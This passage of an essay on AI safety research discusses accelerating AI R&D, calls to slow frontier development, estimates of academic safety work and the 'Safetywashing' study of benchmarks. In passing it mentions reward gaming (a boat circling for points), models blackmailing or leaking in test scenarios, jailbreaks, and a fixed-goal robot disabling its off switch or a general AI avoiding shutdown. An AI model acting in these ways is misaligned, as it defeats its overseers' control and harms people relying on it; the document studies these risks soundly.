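This matters more as capabilities research speeds up. METR was given unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the change. If models improve twice as fast, a safety team has to double in size to put in the same work between one generation and the next, unless AI speeds up its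 work too. (In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), readers can see the conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.)

Enlarging safety work is the less controversial remedy. A company can do it alone, and OpenAI's 77 percent rise shows that it can happen within a year, partly by moving existing staff. The old objection that safety researchers had nothing useful to work on is weaker now that companies have misbehaving agents to study. In practice, though, Superalignment's experience suggests that a promised share means little unless the company says what it is a share of, who will measure it and when it will be reached. A company could also meet a target by relabelling research it was already doing, or by choosing safety work that improves its products. It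 can also truthfully announce record safety spending while the share spent on safety falls.

### Calls to slow capabilities work

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems* and now ran Anthropic, and Jack Clark, who had written with Amodei about the boat that went round in circles.

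The letter's signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacked such tools. One of their main worries was that AI would soon speed up its own development. Headlines made the letter sound stronger than it was. The signatories wanted to be able to coordinate later and did not call for a change of pace now, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

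In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. On 12 September Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

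The most obvious objection is that no company wants to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described much the same trap as Jones had. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow. He wanted all companies to slow together, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy, but it shows how little a call for restraint changes by itself. A law would solve the problem among American companies but wouldn't settle what foreign ones do, so the employees asked for an international effort.

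Companies can pause briefly without an agreement. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the July incident while it tightened security. But restricting one model can mostly shift research to others, as happened in OpenAI's data from August. On 7 August, the company restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI tracked fell by 59 percent, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17 percent. This offset about 85 percent of the fall, so total use dropped by only about 2 percent. A limit on a company's total research computing would be harder to get around this way, but a government would need a way to check it.

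David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to Amodei's plan for a different reason, Axios reported in December. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Large laboratories can handle audits and waiting periods more easily than new competitors can, so it matters who writes the rules and which companies they cover. Sacks's objection applies less to a rule that binds only the few laboratories with the strongest models. A delay would also do harm if AI would have cured diseases in the meantime, and nobody knows how much safety researchers would achieve in an extra 90 days.

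The US government has so far settled for a milder approach. A Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* cites a White House statement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to set up a safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The accord is not binding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). As reported, it sets no minimum size for the safety teams, and an auditor could check a company's models thoroughly without learning what share of its researchers, chips or money goes to safety.

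## Disagreement over what counts as safety work

Even a company that disclosed what every researcher and chip was doing would have to decide which work to count as safety. Some critics think existing counts leave out many academics whose work will help to control a general AI, while others think the counts include a lot of research that mainly makes AI more capable.

### The academics nobody counted

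Farquhar's budget study excluded people who worked on subjects like verification and transparency for reasons other than superintelligence. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech, a PhD student, tried to work out how much this exclusion mattered. He reasoned that some capabilities research also makes present-day systems safer, and that some research on the safety of those systems will help with general AI. Academia is so big that even a small overlap could amount to as much work as all the dedicated groups were doing.

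Robustness is a simple example, because a system that a little noise can break is both unsafe and not very good. Transparency means letting people see what a trained system has learned and what it is aiming at. Many academics studied it for their own reasons, but it was also central to 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning general AI in a summary that Leech cited. Academics had also spent years on ways for machines to learn goals from behaviour, including the inverse reinforcement learning that CHAI planned to work on. Stanford had a Center for AI Safety that studied many of these topics without mentioning general AI or alignment.

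Leech estimated the relevant share of academic AI work with this formula:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes to capabilities, and S is the share that goes to short-term safety, meaning the safety of present-day systems. CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety. SL is the part of short-term safety work that helps with general AI.

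He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. None of the percentages is obvious, and he invited readers to put in their own. The values here are only an illustration. With 90,000 academics, C = 0.8, S = 0.05, CS = 0.05 and SL = 0.1:

(0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.004 + 0.005 = 0.009

That is 0.9 percent of the work, or the equivalent of 810 people. Leech assumed that this kind of work is 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at general AI, so the 810 would achieve as much as 162 dedicated researchers.

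There were few dedicated safety researchers to compare with the academics. Leech found that 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and he knew of 37 who were full-time. In this example, the academics do more safety work than all 94 forum authors combined, even after the academics' work is heavily discounted.

The trouble is that the answer depends heavily on SL, which nobody has measured:

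| SL (%) | Relevant academic work, in people | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 16 |
| 5 | 405 | 81 |
| 10 | 810 | 162 |
| 30 | 2,430 | 486 |

SL multiplies both halves of the formula, so doubling it doubles the result. The academics match the 37 full-time researchers when SL is about 2.3 percent, and the 94 forum authors at about 5.8 percent. Someone who expects general AI to resemble present-day systems may find 10 or even 30 percent reasonable, while anyone who thinks it will need entirely new methods will put SL close to zero, and then even 100,000 academics add very little.

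The formula can also count the same work twice. If the 5 percent for short-term safety already includes capabilities work that also counts as safety work, only the S × SL term belongs in the formula, and the result falls from 810 to 450.

Other choices make the estimate too low. Leech left out industry, academics outside computer science, and the advantages universities have in senior supervisors, political influence and government money. He was confident that academics made a notable contribution but had little confidence in any particular number.

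### Replies from the field

The most serious objection in the comments was that the control problem probably needs "really focused attention". Buck, a commenter, thought that people with other aims would rarely help with its core. He guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value.

That guess implies a much larger discount than Leech's. If the 94 forum authors did 70 percent of the valuable work, everyone else did as much as 40 more forum authors would have. Divided among the 810 academics in the example, that makes each one about a twentieth as useful as a forum author, a discount of 95 percent. But the guess was one person's impression, and a community that rates its own work highly isn't the best judge of how that work compares with other people's.

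Leech's examples didn't help his case. He listed nine academic contributions from two decades, but thought two pieces of work that dedicated researchers had produced in a single year were more significant. He said the nine were just ones he had happened across.

Another commenter wondered how much less useful a researcher is for not knowing about the risk at all, and could imagine anything from 10 to 98 percent. Applied to the 810 academics, that range gives the equivalent of anywhere from 729 fully useful researchers down to about 16.

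Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said that nearly every neglected problem has a large related field. Someone else gave the example of animal welfare, which is still neglected even though thousands of biologists study animals. If all causes get similar help from related fields, counting that help doesn't change their ranking.

This is a good reply if the question is which cause to fund, but it doesn't defend a ratio of safety to capabilities research. The absolute number matters for that ratio, and Leech pointed out that safety researchers also need to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is coming.

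The total number of safety researchers can also hide a shortage in one area. If a safe general AI needs both robustness and alignment, a thousand academics working on robustness can't make up for having only five people on alignment. The same applies within a single subject. A commenter who was putting AI systems into hospital radiology clinics thought that over 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how the systems work. He considered the rest still very neglected.

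Leech did not think his estimate should change the priority of AI safety. He wanted to correct the count and draw attention to useful work elsewhere. Even if the field was bigger than people thought, he wrote, it was still extremely small compared with investment in capabilities, and "highly neglected relative to its importance". That seems right on his numbers, since more than 99 percent of academic AI work in the illustrative example does nothing for the control problem.

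### Research that serves both purposes

Leech's critics worried about work that improved safety without being intended to. The opposite worry is that people who intend to work on safety end up mainly making AI more capable.

For example, Ben Garfinkel, whom Leech quoted in the comments, imagined training a house-cleaning robot with a simple reward for removing dust. The robot might throw away valuables because they were dusty, or rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside, so nobody would buy it. Finding a way to give it the right goal would solve a small alignment problem and also make the robot sellable.

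Garfinkel saw this as good news, because companies can't sell the robot until they have done at least some alignment work, which gives them a strong financial reason to do it. The radiology commenter reported similar pressure in hospitals, where his team had to build extra AI models to check that a scan showed the right body part the right way up. The commenter concluded that some of the work at dedicated safety organisations was not neglected. Leech, however, feared that methods for aligning weak systems might themselves be weak, while also speeding up progress on capabilities.

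The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a language model, over many pairs. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The developers don't have to specify what a good answer is, which was the trouble with the boat in CoastRunners. Paul Christiano, one of the method's main architects, led the language model alignment team at OpenAI. The method also helped turn language models that only continued a piece of text into assistants that follow instructions, and companies have made a great deal of money from these assistants.

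Whether this was safety research depends on the test:

- By motive it was, at least for the people who developed it to deal with badly specified goals.
- By content it was too, because it concerns what a system aims at.
- By effect it is hard to say, because it made models both better behaved and much more useful, and the second effect may have brought in money that sped up everything else.

A laboratory with 100 researchers might have 5 who study how to contain a misbehaving AI and 15 who work on human feedback. Its safety share would be 20 percent if human feedback counts as safety work and 5 percent if it does not. The same choice affects counts of published papers. In the count of three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, alignment training and scalable oversight made up 621 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 27 percent. Excluding them would lower the 2026 safety share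 from 8.3 percent to about 6 percent, if the mixture was the same in that year, but the share would still have risen steeply since 2023.

A better test in principle is whether a piece of work improves safety more than it improves capability. One of Leech's commenters defended the dedicated groups on this ground. But the test requires measuring both effects, and people who count researchers have no way to do that.

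### The "Safetywashing" study

The most systematic attempt to separate the two came from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They looked at benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, and asked whether the safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability. Their method had three steps:

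1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
2. They found the one weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

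They also calculated the correlation with the amount of computing used in training, for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it. These are some of the results:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities (%) | Correlation with training compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 81.6 |
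| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Discrim-Eval | Not discriminating in decisions | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
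| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. By that standard, several of the safety benchmarks in effect measured capabilities. Ren and colleagues counted correlations under 40 percent as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capabilities.

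A developer could therefore train a bigger model, report that it was more truthful and better at ethics, and call this progress on safety. Ren and colleagues named this "safetywashing". They complained that Google DeepMind had used one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although scores on that part had a 76.8 percent correlation with capabilities. The test's makers had included that part only for comparison.

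The results for human preferences are directly relevant to human feedback. People like clever answers, so making a model cleverer can raise the ratings they give it. Some of the best models without chat training even scored higher than many chat models on MT-Bench.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. For language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, while another measure, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model usually does better on it. Researchers using either measure could truthfully say they were studying calibration.

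Ren and colleagues suggested three reasons why capabilities work gets labeled as safety work. Other researchers assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and applicants want grants. Team labels are a particular problem for headcounts like McAleese's, because a researcher who moves from a safety team to a product team may leave the count without changing projects.

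### How far the correlations go

The study's "around half" refers to benchmarks, not to people, papers or money, so halving every estimate of the safety field on that basis would be a mistake. Ren and colleagues also did not test interpretability, the largest subject in both conference counts, because it had no well-established benchmark.

A correlation across models also doesn't show what a particular piece of research achieved. Newer cars tend to be both faster and safer than old ones, but seat belts don't make cars faster. A method that makes one model more truthful without making it more capable would still be safety progress, even if bigger models are also more truthful. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing methods on a single model, but they doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

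The paper's results are more helpful for deciding where another researcher would be useful. If truthfulness improves whenever companies train a larger model, a safety researcher may do more good working on sycophancy, which got worse. This applies the old neglectedness argument within the field, and it is the most useful part of the paper for anyone choosing a project.

Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, but the correlations don't support that. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they like, was never a good test of whether a machine would resist being switched off. Ren and colleagues themselves wrote that if dangerous cases persist in more capable models, existing alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. A poor benchmark is evidence that a measurement is missing, but it doesn't show whether alignment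 research is useful.

Later papers have sometimes simplified the finding. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites it as evidence that safety scores are strongly correlated with general capabilities, but this was true of only about half the benchmarks, and for several others the correlation was negative. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes safety and capabilities as only partially correlated. It also reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. If so, dedicated safety work can achieve something that scaling doesn't.

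Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and found that the connection with capability depended on how they scored the test. One benchmark, R-Judge, gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each is unsafe. The correlation between its headline score and a test of general knowledge was 0.76. When they looked only at how often a model recognised harmless records as harmless, the correlation was 0.16. (The headline score has problems of its own. A program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models.)

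The 0.16 figure had been 0.85 when they tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues tested 26 and found much the same pattern in a separate set of 27 models without chat training, so their main results are probably more reliable. But exact percentages from a couple of dozen models deserve some caution, especially since all those models are now old.

More capable models can also be more dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), several benchmarks have produced early evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

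Yu, Engelmann and colleagues argued in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) that greater ability does not by itself make a model safer, because GPT-5 could help somebody design a weapon and GPT-2 was not good enough to. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks that people had already defined. Those risks might not include a general AI's first attempt to avoid shutdown. Developers of safety benchmarks interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often did not know whether or how others were using their work, and one said they had often found such benchmarks "quite lacking".

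### Safety as part of building AI

Some researchers would rather not separate work on existential risk from other safety work. *AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled examples that make a classifier less accurate. It treats such work as a continuation of long-standing safety engineering for aircraft and medicines, and argues that a focus on existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects that this focus makes bias, privacy and misinformation peripheral to the field. Under these definitions, many of Leech's academics were already safety researchers, and their work needs no discount for motive. It may still need one in an estimate of how much it helps make general AI safe.

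Stuart Russell reached a similar position, though he was very worried about general AI. He wanted value alignment to be, in the words of a forum post's title, an "intrinsic part" of the field's mainstream agenda (*Stuart Russell*). In *AI*, the slides for a talk, he asked, "Can we change the way AI defines itself?" He pointed out that nobody calls fusion researchers Luddites for saying that a reactor needs containment. He answered Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars by comparing the situation to spending billions on moving humanity there "with no plan for what to breathe".

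People at DeepMind have made the same argument by comparing AI to a bridge. A firm that builds a bridge does not rely on only a few specialists to make sure it stays up, because a bridge has to stay up to do its job.

Russell had a technical reason for thinking that AI could work this way. The field had mostly assumed that someone outside the machine would supply its goal. Like the paperclip machine, a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch. Russell proposed a robot that tries to give people what they want but is unsure what that is. If people will switch it off only when that is better for them, the robot should let them. Russell later argued that the standard approach of giving machines fixed goals would become untenable in practice, as designers found they could not specify goals completely and correctly. He proposed a new approach based on machines that are uncertain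 about what people want. A researcher who built such a robot would be doing capabilities and safety research at once.

If the whole field worked like that, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would mean very little. A bridge-building firm might have 100 engineers, none with "safety" in their job title. Its share of safety engineers would be zero if counted by title, but could be 100 percent if counted by the content of their work, since everyone is working on something that has to stand up. Neither figure would be a reason to worry about using the firm's bridges.

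The share of an AI company's staff counted as working on safety could fall because the company had made safety part of everyone's job. OpenAI suggested it was doing this when it broke up its Superalignment team.

Engineers can show that a bridge is safe, so the public doesn't have to rely on a firm's own claims. Open Philanthropy's staff had seen no clear way to show that a general AI is safe. Russell was also describing what AI research ought to become. While most of the field still left safety to others, the number of people working on it separately was a fair rough measure of the total.
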